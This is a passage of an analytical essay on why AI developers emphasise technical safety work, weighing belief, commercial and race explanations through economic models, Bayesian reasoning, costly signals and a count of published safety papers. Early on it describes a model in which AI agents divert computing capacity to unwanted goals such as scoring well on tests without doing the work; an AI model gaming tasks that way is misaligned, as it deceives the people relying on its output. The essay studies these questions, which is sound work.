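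*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) deals directly with shared risk. Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, imagines firms that give computing capacity to AI agents. Each agent may divert some of it to a task its owner never wanted, such as getting a high score on a test without doing the work.

Wages partly limit how much the agents divert. If the agents divert more, firms have less useful AI for their staff to work with, so the firms want fewer staff and wages fall. Lower wages make the remaining useful AI more profitable, and because the agents' goals include profit as well as test scores, they divert less.

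However, diversion also raises the chance of a disaster that hits every firm. A disaster would reduce profits but not test scores, so as it becomes more likely, the agents have less reason to do useful work and they divert more capacity. With one set of illustrative numbers, Pinter's model economy can settle with either about 3 per cent or about 87 per cent of capacity diverted.

Each investor treats the chance of disaster as fixed, since one investor barely affects it. In the basic model, investors therefore buy too much AI capacity, and a small coordinated cut would leave people better off. A small coordinated shift of spending from capacity to checking what the agents do could also leave people better off. These results depend on the set-up. In an example with two industries, investors buy too little capacity in one of them. Pinter asked AI models for plausible numbers to use in the basic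 model. Their central answers implied little diversion and a low risk of disaster, but these answers are not measurements of either.

In Tsoy's model, the shortfall arises between a seller and its customers, who could in principle fix it with a better contract. In Pinter's, the disaster hurts firms that have no contract with whoever caused it, so those firms need some kind of coordination. Pinter doesn't model how a developer spends its safety budget, so the paper supports the commercial explanation only by analogy. The analogy with the $5 million example is fairly close, though, because the company in that example also skips the measure that mostly protects other people.

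### Whether warnings of catastrophe are marketing

The commercial explanation accounts less easily for developers' warnings about AI, unless the warnings are themselves a sales pitch. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) argues that insiders who talk about extinction are really claiming that their work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment. The Straits Times' *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* compares Mythos, which Anthropic restricted to a few vetted companies, with GPT-2, which OpenAI in 2019 called too dangerous to release and then released without disaster. The comparison is weaker than it looks because Mythos had found previously unknown security flaws in several operating systems.

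In *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen*, Smith (2026) argues that the warnings are terrible marketing. He imagines a door-to-door salesman selling a microwave that cooks perfectly but paralyses the whole family and has a 2 to 25 per cent chance of destroying the human race. Smith says he would see the salesman out and call the FBI.

Smith and Serazio may have different buyers in mind. Smith's salesman is talking to the public, while Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, is mainly interested in investors, as OpenAI and Anthropic consider selling shares on the stock market. Serazio, a professor of communication, is answering Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote that the people building AI sincerely think it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Serazio accepts that a warning can be sincere but says it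 still helps to sell the technology, "intentional or not".

His own research gives some reason for doubt. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and empowerment for entrepreneurs. When companies pay to reach the public, they apparently promote everyday uses, such as organising a book club. Even if emphasising safety helps a company's business, that benefit is a motive only if the company would say something different without it.

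A better objection is that most of the largest technology companies have played the danger down. In 2016 Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called fears of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid. Jeff Bezos of Amazon said in 2018 that the idea was overhyped, and in 2023 Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that most developers use, compared AI to a microwave oven. If talk of extinction sold AI, these men had plenty of reason to join in. Elon Musk was the main exception.

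The marketing theory can account for this if young companies need to impress investors, while established ones have more to lose from regulation. That is plausible, but if both warnings and reassurance count as evidence of commercial motives, the theory has to be tested some other way, such as by looking at what one person has said over time. In 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. By November 2023, when he had a very successful product to sell, he said he didn't think everyone would go extinct, and his 2024 essay on the coming "Intelligence Age" didn't mention extinction at all. This looks more like a company finding its warnings awkward than one using them to sell, though he may have changed his mind.

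Dai suggests another way warnings could be useful, which bears more directly on the preference for technical safety. If alignment is extremely important and extremely hard, any work on it deserves applause, and the public should leave it to the experts, many of whom work for the companies. But frightened people don't always leave things to experts. In March 2023, Musk and many others signed an open letter calling for an immediate moratorium on training more powerful systems, so a company that wanted to avoid regulation would be taking quite a risk by frightening people.

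## The view that competition leaves developers little else to do

A company that believed its own warnings could simply stop building. The usual explanation of why it doesn't is the race argument, which goes roughly like this:

1. Somebody will build very powerful AI whether or not any particular company does.
2. A careful company that stops on its own hands the lead to a less careful rival.
3. So the careful company does more good by staying at the frontier.
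4. Once there, the best thing it can do is make its own systems safer and hope that other companies copy it.

Anthropic has called its position a "calculated bet" of this kind, in a passage that the Hacker News commenter kouteiheika quoted with some scorn. Amodei (2026) adds a political side to the argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that not building AI deprives people of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". The competition argument would also explain why Anthropic retreated in 2026 from an earlier promise to pause.

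Some evidence supports the first step. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 study that counted 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries. The people behind several of them dismissed worries about safety. But very few of those programmes could pay for a frontier model today, which means far fewer than 72 organisations would have to stop.

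The fourth step leads to technical safety only if the company expects no rule to bind its rivals in time. It also depends on the hope that other companies will copy the careful one, which Anthropic calls a "race to the top". Bond's *Critics are worried about Anthropic's influence after first day of public trading* reports that, on the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei said that if the company could make the right choices on safety and still be incredibly successful, others would be inspired to do the same. *Don't rely on a race to the top* accepts that competition produces some safety improvements. Customers get upset when a model is unreliable, and once one company has a fix, the others come under pressure to find one. But this pressure doesn't extend to precautions that customers never notice.

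Sam Altman complains about the race between AI developers more than he defends it. At a New York Times conference in late 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading, he was asked whether Anthropic's approach was safe. He said that he didn't know, and that Anthropic didn't really know what OpenAI was doing either, according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*. He called this a "race dynamic in the fog of war" and said it was a bad thing. He wanted shared safety standards and more openness between competitors.

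### What a race does to safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how a race of this kind would affect precautions. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team receives a random capability *c* between 0 and μ, then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins, so taking more precautions lowers a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI is a success with probability *s* and a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, regardless of the safety levels the losing teams chose.

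A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0, a team does not care which team succeeds, and at *e* = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable anybody is, itself included, and one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *e* if there is no disaster, so *se* on average, and the cut gains the team ε*se*/μ. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case it has only added ε to the chance of disaster, at an average cost of ε/*n*. Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the cost:

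$$s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

If this comes to more than 1, they take full precautions.

With μ and *e* both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams it is 80 per cent. If the two teams halve their enmity, they take full precautions and the chance of disaster falls to zero. The teams all cut safety by the same amount, so the most capable team still wins, as it would have if none had cut safety.

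More information can make matters worse. If μ is 2 and *e* is 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows only its own capability takes more risk the weaker it is. When every team's capability is public, the leader takes just enough risk to stay ahead of the team in second place, so a close race is dangerous. Extra teams usually increase the danger, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case weak teams take most of the risks, and a larger field makes a weak winner less likely.

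Altman is probably right to complain about the fog around rivals' capabilities. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) models states racing for a dangerous military technology. It finds that public information is less risky than private information unless a small lead in performance almost settles the race, because states sometimes discover that they are far apart and then compete less. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team also chooses its safety level only once, so no team can use what it knows to catch a rival cheating. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead lets two firms change speed whenever they like. If the firms can hide new capabilities for a while, restraint becomes harder to sustain, because a firm that abandons it can build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

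*Racing to the Precipice* also raises a difficulty for the race explanation. In its model, precautions only set a developer back in the race, so competition should make developers do less safety work, and it's not obvious why they would emphasise it. The race explains the emphasis better if the alternative to technical safety work is slowing down. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious competitor. With a filter, the company can keep selling and loses less of its lead than it would with a delay, so a developer worried about both safety and its rivals will prefer the filter.

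### When safety research makes racers bolder

Even safety work that takes few resources may achieve less in a race than it would without one. In *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, Trager, Bova and colleagues (2022) consider a breakthrough that makes AI systems easier to align and that every company learns about. A company can use it to make its planned system less risky, or to build a more powerful system at the original level of risk. If its rivals are likely to build more powerful systems, it has a strong reason to do the same.

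This is risk compensation, the tendency of people to take more risks when an activity becomes safer. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains that seat belts and bicycle helmets usually keep some of their benefit, but that competition between AI companies can wipe out the entire benefit of a safety breakthrough. The benefit remains if companies are already building the most powerful systems they can, because they cannot use the breakthrough to gain more performance. Small safety improvements may therefore help most when companies are reckless to begin with. Modeling Cooperation thinks a breakthrough is highly unlikely to leave the world in more danger than before, because that would require quite restrictive assumptions.

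*AI Safety* (2024) makes a more extreme argument with the example of a climber who asks for chalk. The chalk helps her climb higher, so if she still falls, she will fall further. Safety measures might likewise postpone the first serious failure until AI is more powerful. But the argument requires certainty that the chalk will make her fall from higher up, and a good safety measure might prevent the fall.

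Fudenberg and Koh's results are more favourable to safety research. In their model, faster progress on safety makes restraint easier to sustain, but it doesn't remove the danger of a race, even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

The size of the leader's advantage also matters. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) considers developers that divide their computing power between safety and performance. If safety greatly reduces performance, subsidies that bring two developers level encourage both to skimp on safety. Helping the stronger one is better, because it can then devote more computing power to safety. This gives some support to the idea that a careful developer should try to stay in front.

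A developer that has invested more in safety than another may reasonably decide that the world would be better off if it won, and race harder. Unfortunately, a less careful developer can think the same about itself. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls this problem the "Saviour's Trap". The trap doesn't require anybody to be foolish or dishonest, but the paper describes its analysis of it as preliminary.

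### Two developers without a profit motive

An example with made-up numbers shows what the race argument can justify on its own. Two developers care only about avoiding catastrophe, and each thinks it is more careful than the other. Each estimates the risk of catastrophe at 5 per cent if both pause, 15 per cent if only it builds, 25 per cent if both build, and 30 per cent if only its rival builds. They can't both be right about who is more careful, but the example only requires each to believe that it is.

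If the rival pauses, a developer faces a 5 per cent risk by pausing and a 15 per cent risk by building, so it should pause. If the rival builds, the developer faces a 30 per cent risk by pausing and a 25 per cent risk by building, so it should build. Each developer therefore does best by doing what the other does. Both would much prefer to pause together, and once they trust each other to pause, neither has a reason to break the agreement.

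Whether a developer should pause depends on how much it trusts its rival not to build. If *p* is the chance that the rival builds, the average risk is 5 + 25*p* per cent from pausing and 15 + 10*p* per cent from building. These are equal when *p* is two-thirds, so a developer with no interest in profit should pause unless it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to build.

Now suppose both developers also want the money. Each would accept 12 percentage points of extra risk to have the market to itself, and 6 points for a share of it. Subtracting these from the risks gives a score for each choice, where lower is better:

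| The developer's choice | Its rival pauses | Its rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 5 | 30 |
| Build, caring only about catastrophe | 15 | 25 |
| Build, also wanting the money | 3 | 19 |

Building is now the better choice whatever the rival does. Even if the rival is certain to pause, a developer prefers to build, because building alone scores 3, pausing together scores 5, and lower scores are better. Both therefore build and score 19, although they could have scored 5 by pausing together. Trust no longer helps, because each would build even if it trusted the other to pause. They would need a rule that penalises building alone by more than 2 points, so that each again prefers to pause if the other does.

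Fear of a rival and desire for profit can produce the same behaviour for a long time. If the rival credibly agreed to stop, a developer driven only by fear would be relieved and stop too, while one that wanted the money would continue unless somebody made it stop.

But profit doesn't always lead to a race. In the example, building alone adds 10 points of risk and brings in 12 points of benefit. If it added 20 points of risk, even the developer that wanted the money would pause when its rival did. Fudenberg and Koh reach a similar result with firms that care only about profit but lose all of it in a disaster. The firms race when the hazard is low. When it is high, racing is no longer stable and they can pace themselves without government help. In between, either outcome can last, depending on what each firm expects of the other.

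Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure how much of a race comes from wanting a commercial prize. Gan models three developers advancing from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Arriving earlier gives a developer a better chance of the prize. A catastrophe would destroy all three developers' prospects, but each counts only its own losses. They take 18 months when they race, but would take 69 months under a common rule chosen to suit them jointly.

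In Gan's main case, racing carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe and the common rule reduces it to 4.1 per cent. The contest for the prize explains about 65 per cent of that difference, and each developer's indifference to the others' losses explains most of the rest. The numbers are only illustrative. The 75 per cent comes from a scenario by a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, and Gan set the developers' desire for the prize just high enough that they spend half their computing power on research that advances capabilities. If racing instead carries a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe, the contest explains 44 per cent of the difference.

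In Gan's model, the three racing developers spend 5 per cent of their computing power on safety research. Forcing all three to spend 25 per cent would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 per cent to 53.6 per cent, which is worthwhile but still far above 4.1 per cent. A developer that slows down alone also achieves much less than the common rule, because its rivals slow only part of the way. The model therefore supports the claim that stopping alone achieves rather little, but it gives much less support to making safety research the main alternative.

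### Whether developers make the race themselves

The argument's first step, that somebody will build powerful AI anyway, is partly self-fulfilling. OpenAI and Anthropic are each among the rivals that the other expects to build it. In the two-developer example, each could start out 70 per cent sure that the other will build. Both would then build, and each would see the other's decision as proof that it had been right.

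In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) saw people behave a little like this. They analysed 338 people who played a racing game in pairs. In each round, a player chose safe development, which moved them one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and earned more immediately. Unsafe choices raised the chance that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

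The researchers had expected players to be more careful when the maximum was 90 per cent than when it was 60, but found no significant difference. Players' general attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices either. Players were more likely to make an unsafe choice if their opponent had just made one, and those who were behind tended to take more risks than those who were ahead. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so the experiment should be repeated before anyone relies heavily on it. The setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt everyone.

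Karpf (2026) writes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that "Nothing about the AI future is inevitable", because regulation changes what the market rewards. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* describes a precedent for restraint, the 1975 Asilomar conference, which did much to stop DNA research from getting ahead of what scientists understood about its risks. But it adds that commercial rivals rarely hold back as scientific ones sometimes do, citing Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus.

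Amodei replies that one company can't end the race. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that a sizable number of organisations can build powerful AI, so a great deal depends on how they build it. He thinks the chance of disaster isn't fixed, because developers can change it by training models carefully, looking inside them and holding them back when something seems wrong.

He is surely right that the odds aren't fixed, but a developer that joins a race can worsen them as well as improve them. In Armstrong and colleagues' model with μ and *e* equal to 1, adding a third team raises the chance of disaster from 50 to 67 per cent. To offset this, the newcomer would have to make the other teams more careful, which is what Anthropic hopes a race to the top will do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, with hardly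 any argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

The developers also helped to start the race that now constrains them. Bond notes that Anthropic began as a breakaway group from OpenAI whose members thought the company wasn't taking safety seriously enough. The split created two strong competitors where there had been one. *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate* judges the company against its original justification for existing and finds that it has moved from internal research and cautious demonstrations towards selling models to Amazon and the military. A developer could reply that it can't change the past and must choose what is best now. That is a fair answer to whether it should stop today, but a weaker one for anyone deciding how far to trust its next prediction that its presence will make things safer.

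The race argument is also convenient for the people who make it, because it lets them keep building. Karpf points out that Amodei's company is currently winning the race he describes. According to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, Anthropic raised 81.3 billion dollars when it went public, and each of its seven co-founders holds a stake worth more than 20 billion. People with that much money involved should examine the argument more carefully than most. But some people who don't run AI companies also find it persuasive. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told NPR that he was scared but found it very hard to imagine AI development stopping or pausing.

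Altman and Amodei have both said that competition leaves them some choice. In September 2026, Altman wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness" and that companies needn't wait for legislation to do more to earn the public's confidence (reported in the Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*). On the day of the share sale, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as safety required and would not give in to business pressure. If they can do these things, competition limits them less than this view suggests.

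How much choice developers have may depend on whether they are ahead. Gadinis thinks Anthropic was able to delay its Mythos model partly because it felt it was "leading the pack". Players in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment also tended to be more careful when they were ahead, so a developer that has fallen behind may find Amodei's promise much harder to keep.

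## How the three explanations can be told apart, and how they combine

An outsider can learn very little about Amodei's motives from his promise to take as long as safety requires. Someone who believed in technical safety would make that promise, but so would someone selling shares or someone who feared careless rivals. Much of the public evidence about developers has the same weakness. They publish alignment research and give speeches about safety, and all three explanations predict this.

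Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows why such evidence settles nothing. If *H*₁, *H*₂ and *H*₃ are the three explanations and *E* is an observation, then:

$$P(H_i \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H_i)\,P(H_i)}{\sum_j P(E \mid H_j)\,P(H_j)}$$

Each explanation's new probability is its earlier probability multiplied by the chance of the observation if that explanation is true, rescaled so that the three add up to 1.

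Suppose, for illustration, that the three explanations start out equally likely and that a developer would publish alignment research with probability 0.9 under each of them. After it publishes, each explanation still has a probability of one-third. Now suppose the developer withdraws a profitable product because of a danger that nobody outside the company had noticed. If the probability of that is 0.6 under the belief explanation, 0.2 under the commercial one and 0.4 under the race one, dividing each figure by their total of 1.2 gives the explanations new probabilities of 50, 17 and 33 per cent.

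If the developer had faced the same choice and kept selling, the chances would have been 0.4 under belief, 0.8 under commerce and 0.6 under the race, and the probabilities of the three explanations would have become 22, 44 and 33 per cent. The race explanation stays at a third whether the developer withdraws or keeps selling, so with these numbers the choice only helps to distinguish belief from commerce. A second withdrawal would shift the probabilities further, to 64, 7 and 29 per cent, but only if it was independent of the first. Five speeches from one communications department are not fully independent, so they count as closer to one observation than to five.

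*Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, a guide to a method used by intelligence analysts, calls the power of evidence to separate hypotheses "diagnosticity". The analyst draws a grid with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side, then looks for the most diagnostic items. Political scientists have a similar idea in the "hoop test", which an explanation must pass to stay in contention. Publishing alignment research is a test of this kind. If a developer published none, that would count against all three explanations, but publishing some doesn't favour any of them over the others. A "smoking gun" test is more useful, because passing it is enough to sustain an explanation, according to *Qualitative & Multi-Method Research, Spring 2014*.

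Bayes' rule in this form needs explanations that exclude each other, and these three don't. The calculation still works if each explanation is treated as a claim that one motive is the main one. It leaves out any fourth explanation, such as that companies full of engineers turn to engineering out of habit. There are also too few frontier developers to measure a figure like 0.6 by counting cases. *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing* (Fairfield and Charman, 2017) treats such probabilities as rational degrees of belief given limited information, so two careful people could choose different numbers.

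### Acts that cost something

The most useful observations are often costly signals, acts that reveal a motive because they require a sacrifice that an actor without the motive wouldn't make. Game Theory 101 gives the example of economic sanctions. They also hurt the country that imposes them, so a government that cares little about a dispute won't impose them.

Suppose looking careful is worth $10 million to a developer because it attracts customers and staff. A developer that also fears AI values the reduction in risk at a further $30 million, so it will pay up to $40 million for a safety measure. Both kinds of developer would buy a $5 million measure, so outsiders can't use the purchase to tell them apart. Only the fearful developer would buy a $25 million measure. Neither would buy a $50 million one, so a refusal doesn't prove that a developer is indifferent. Outsiders also have to guess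 what looking careful is worth. If a share sale raised that value from $10 million to $30 million, both kinds would buy the $25 million measure, and it would no longer distinguish them.

A brief by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, sorts costly signals in AI into four kinds:

1. Tying hands: a public commitment, such as a promise to test models, that would be embarrassing to break.
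2. Sunk costs: money spent at the start, for example on testing facilities.
3. Instalment costs: a price that falls due later, such as continuing checks on a system.
4. Reducible costs: money spent at the start that the spender may recover, as with research into more interpretable models.

CSET's list of costly signals is mainly about how governments and companies can make their intentions believable, but it also helps to identify motives. A reducible cost, meaning one that can be recovered over time, is poor evidence against the commercial explanation, because the company may expect to get the money back through a better product. A public promise is also weak evidence of motive until the company has to give something up to keep it.

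Giving up money is also different from falling behind competitors. A developer that fears careless rivals might willingly give up $25 million but refuse a three-month delay that let one of them overtake it.

### What each explanation predicts

The explanations differ most clearly on four points of dispute.

| Point of dispute | Belief | Commercial | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research with no product use | A lot, aimed at the worst dangers | Little, unless it helps with staff, reputation or regulators | More when the developer is well ahead, less when rivals are close |
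| Decisions that lose money | Accepts losses when safety work is unfinished | Accepts losses only to avoid larger ones | Accepts losses that don't help rivals |
| Binding institutional measures | Mild support or indifference | Supports rules that cost it little or burden rivals | Supports rules that bind every serious rival |
| Private and public statements | The same confidence in technical work | Private talk of safety as a way to sell | The same fear of rivals |

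Large, lasting spending on research with no product use would count against the commercial explanation, unless the work benefited the company in some other way. If a company neglected such research even though its own researchers thought it important, that would count against the belief explanation. The race explanation would be weakened if spending on this research didn't depend on how close rivals were, for example if a developer with a long lead spent no more on it than one struggling to keep up.

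When a decision loses a developer money, looking at who gains from it can help tell the explanations apart. If a developer gave up a large profit with no prospect of getting it back, the profit motive would be hard to use as an explanation. If it took a serious risk for profit in a market where it had no competitors, fear of rivals couldn't be the reason. If it released a model after its own tests had shown that the safeguards didn't work, that would count against belief, since a developer that relied on technical safety work would want to finish it first.

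A developer caught in a race it dislikes should want a rule that binds everyone, so lobbying against an enforceable one would be strong evidence against the race explanation. Pressing for a rule that cost the developer more than its competitors would count against the commercial explanation. The belief explanation is harder to test this way, because someone confident in engineering could think laws either useful or unnecessary. But it would be odd for such a person to fight a law that only required the technical work the company said it was already doing.

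Private statements could weaken the belief explanation if they showed that leaders doubted the methods they praised in public, and the race explanation if they showed that leaders thought their rivals were far behind or willing to stop. Private statements that match public ones are less informative. They count against the idea that executives invent their concern to sell products, but not against the weaker commercial explanation, in which everybody is sincere and profitable projects get more funding. Private records would count against that weaker explanation only if they showed companies repeatedly choosing safety over revenue when the two conflicted.

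### How sincere people come to believe what pays

People's personal investments can be better evidence of their beliefs than their emails. In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) asked whether the managers who packaged and traded American mortgages had expected the crash of 2007–2009. They took names from the attendance list of a 2006 industry conference and looked up the managers' homes in public records. Anyone who expected a crash should have sold a second home, or at least not bought one. Instead, the managers increased their exposure to housing in 2004–2006, and their homes did worse as investments than those of lawyers and of share analysts at similar firms.

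Cheng and colleagues couldn't see whether the managers had bet against housing in some other way, but the purchases don't look like those of people who knew a crash was coming. The managers apparently believed in the housing market, and their jobs rewarded them for it. Cheng and colleagues note that distorted beliefs and bad incentives can reinforce each other.

A similar combination could arise in AI even if nobody changed their mind. Suppose technical work has a 50 per cent chance of making AI safe, and five possible founders estimate that chance at 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 per cent. Their average estimate is correct. But only the two most optimistic want to start a company, so investors who want to fund a frontier developer have to choose between them. Those two estimates average 65 per cent, so the people running the companies are too optimistic, although all five gave honest estimates.

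Staff also select themselves by choosing whether to join and stay. In the discussion of *irresponsible companies can be made of responsible employees*, an OpenAI employee writes that lots of people who worry about extinction refuse to join the company, and that people who care a lot often become stressed and leave. The same employee thinks most people have no strong beliefs about where their work is heading, so selection may leave a company with indifferent staff as well as hopeful ones. The post argues that a company can unintentionally lose its worried employees by underfunding their work.

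Money also attracts people. Jasmine Sun, a writer who interviews AI researchers, told 80,000 Hours that many people in the field think anyone without a stake in frontier AI will have no economic leverage in future. Qureshi, who interviewed her, also lists genuine optimism and technological determinism among the motives Sun found. These three motives match the commercial, belief and race explanations fairly well, and all three are apparently present among the researchers building frontier AI.

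After people join, their beliefs can also be shaped by motivated reasoning, the tendency to reach conclusions one would like to be true, usually without noticing. Bénabou and Tirole (2016), in *Mindful Economics*, describe it as a trade-off between accuracy and desirability. People have a stronger incentive to ignore bad news when they own an asset that is hard to sell and will be worth more if the news is good, and the incentive grows with the size of the holding. Shares that an employee can't yet sell are an asset of this kind.

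Bénabou and Tirole cite a 1995 experiment in which pairs of people argued opposite sides of a lawsuit over a traffic accident. The researchers gave both sides the same case file and rewarded them for accurately predicting how the judge had ruled. Their predictions were much further apart when they learned which side they were on before reading the file than when they learned it afterwards. Reasoning skill may not prevent this bias, since other studies Bénabou and Tirole review found that people who did best on tests of reasoning and numeracy were more likely than others to explain away awkward evidence on politically charged subjects.

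Denial can also spread through an organisation. If a project could end in disaster, each person who ignores the warnings and carries on makes the disaster worse, which makes the warnings more unpleasant for everyone else to face. Bénabou and Tirole say this is more likely when colleagues share the same fate and the disaster is rare but very bad. Frontier developers seem to fit that description, although the paper isn't about them.

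Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, discusses these pressures as someone about to face them. He was joining Anthropic to help design Claude's character, and he thought that companies like it were building a technology with at least a 10 per cent chance of destroying humanity's future. He worried that his salary, shares and new colleagues might distort his views, but he had published many of those views before he joined, which the lawsuit experiment suggests is the right order. He planned to accept the shares for the time being and to manage his finances so that he could afford to leave.

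An Anthropic employee replied that the value of their shares had almost no effect on their decisions, and that their social surroundings and secure, high-status job were bigger sources of bias. Another commenter objected that people aren't aware of everything that influences them. Both could be right. Giving up the shares would remove one source of bias but leave the employee with the same friends and job.

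Motivated reasoning does not easily explain why anyone would believe that their employer might help to kill everybody, because that belief is not comforting. People may instead take comfort in the belief behind the Saviour's Trap, that AI is dangerous but their own company is the careful one. One commenter on the post about irresponsible companies finds it worrying that so many people at different AI companies think their own employer would use power better than whoever replaced it.

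But anyone who attributes both optimism and alarm to motivated reasoning is no longer testing the theory. Another commenter there warns that a critic can always explain away a negative result by claiming that the real mechanism is more indirect. Critics of AI companies also have careers and friends, which could bias their own reasoning. The theory is more useful when it makes a prediction that could fail, such as that people's estimates of risk will fall after they receive shares.

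### What it means for one motive to matter more

A researcher may work on RLHF because she fears what AI could do, while her employer funds the work because customers like the result, so sincere belief and commercial motives can both explain the same work. Asking which motive matters more therefore means asking what the developer would do without each one.

One way to tell the three explanations apart is to imagine the same company without profit, belief or competition in turn, and ask how far it would still favour technical safety over other kinds. Giving it an endowment and no shareholders would remove profit. Putting people in charge who think technical methods are hopeless would remove belief, and an enforceable rule that stopped every rival would remove competition.

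The influence of belief, profit and competition can't always be divided into percentages. Suppose a project needs 10 points of support to go ahead. If belief and profit each supply 6, removing either one stops the project, so neither matters more. If each supplies 12, removing one makes no difference, but removing both stops the project. If belief supplies 4 and profit supplies 11, the project can go ahead without belief but not without profit, so profit matters more.

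The effect of losing a motive also depends on when it disappears. Anthropic would probably not exist if its founders had never worried about AI. If its leaders stopped worrying tomorrow, the company would continue the alignment research that customers pay for, but it would be much more likely to cut the research that customers never notice.

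## Whether research follows product value, and what groups without products study

If profit decides which safety research developers continue, they should publish mostly on topics that improve their products and little on topics that customers never notice. Several groups of researchers have counted the papers. Universities, charities and government bodies are a useful comparison because they don't sell AI products.

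### What three developers published

Delaney and colleagues collected 80 papers on technical safety that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They judged each paper mainly by its title and abstract and put it in the category that fit best. They also considered how each kind of research might affect a company's reputation, its dealings with regulators and the usefulness of its models. They gave no scores, so the table condenses their judgements.

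| Area | Papers | Reputation | Regulation | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | 31 (39%) | Fewer offensive answers | Fewer unlawful answers | Large gain |
| Interpretability | 19 (24%) | Weak with customers, helps hiring | Could ease compliance or invite rules | Indirect, perhaps significant |
| Robustness (coping with unusual or hostile inputs) | 10 (13%) | Fewer embarrassing failures | Needed in fields such as surgery | Opens up high-stakes uses |
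| Safety evaluations | 9 (11%) | Supports claims of safety | Strong, and lets companies shape the tests | Some lessons for improving models |
| Power-seeking | 3 (4%) | Small for now | Little direct effect | May reduce it |
| Honesty | 3 (4%) | Builds trust | Rules unlikely soon | Large gain |
| Safety by design (alternatives to today's methods) | 2 (3%) | Little | Little | Little, may reduce it |
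| Unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge) | 2 (3%) | Fewer damaging leaks | Helps with privacy law | Little |
| Model organisms (models made to misbehave for study) | 1 (1%) | Could backfire | Could invite rules and lawsuits | Little |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | Blame is hard to assign | Hard to write rules for | Valuable as AI agents spread |
| Control (limiting the harm a misaligned model can do) | 0 | Mostly among experts | None known | Little, beyond allowing more uses |

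The four largest areas account for 69 of the 80 papers, and all four give a company something it can use. Model organisms and safety by design, which offer a company very little, together account for three. So far, this is what the commercial explanation predicts.

Interpretability fits the product-value explanation less well. Customers barely notice it and the gains to the product are uncertain, yet it is the second-largest area. Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers, 12 of 17 according to Delaney and colleagues' text, although their tables list 19 in total. The smaller total may be left over from an earlier version of the study, in which faulty code excluded some relevant papers. On either total, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published only five to seven papers between them, although they had much the same commercial reasons to do this work. Delaney and colleagues suggest that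 Anthropic's values and history may explain the difference, which would support the belief explanation for that one company.

Honesty is the reverse case. A model that makes fewer things up is worth a lot of money, yet the three companies published only three papers on honesty. They may have kept some of the work to themselves, since a company would rather not give its rivals a technique that makes models both safer and better. Publishing interpretability research, by contrast, does a company little harm. The published papers therefore probably understate how much of the companies' research helps their products.

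The 39 per cent for human feedback also combines two kinds of work. RLHF improves chatbots now, as does a version in which an AI judges the answers against written principles. Other methods are meant for a possible future in which people can't judge a model's work unaided. In "debate", two AI systems criticise each other's arguments and a person picks the winner. In iterated amplification, a person works with many copies of a trusted AI, developers train a stronger AI to imitate the whole team, and the process repeats. Someone who feared superintelligence would want plenty of research on debate and amplification. Delaney and colleagues expect companies to prefer the methods that bring benefits sooner, but they don't report how many of the 31 papers cover each kind of work.

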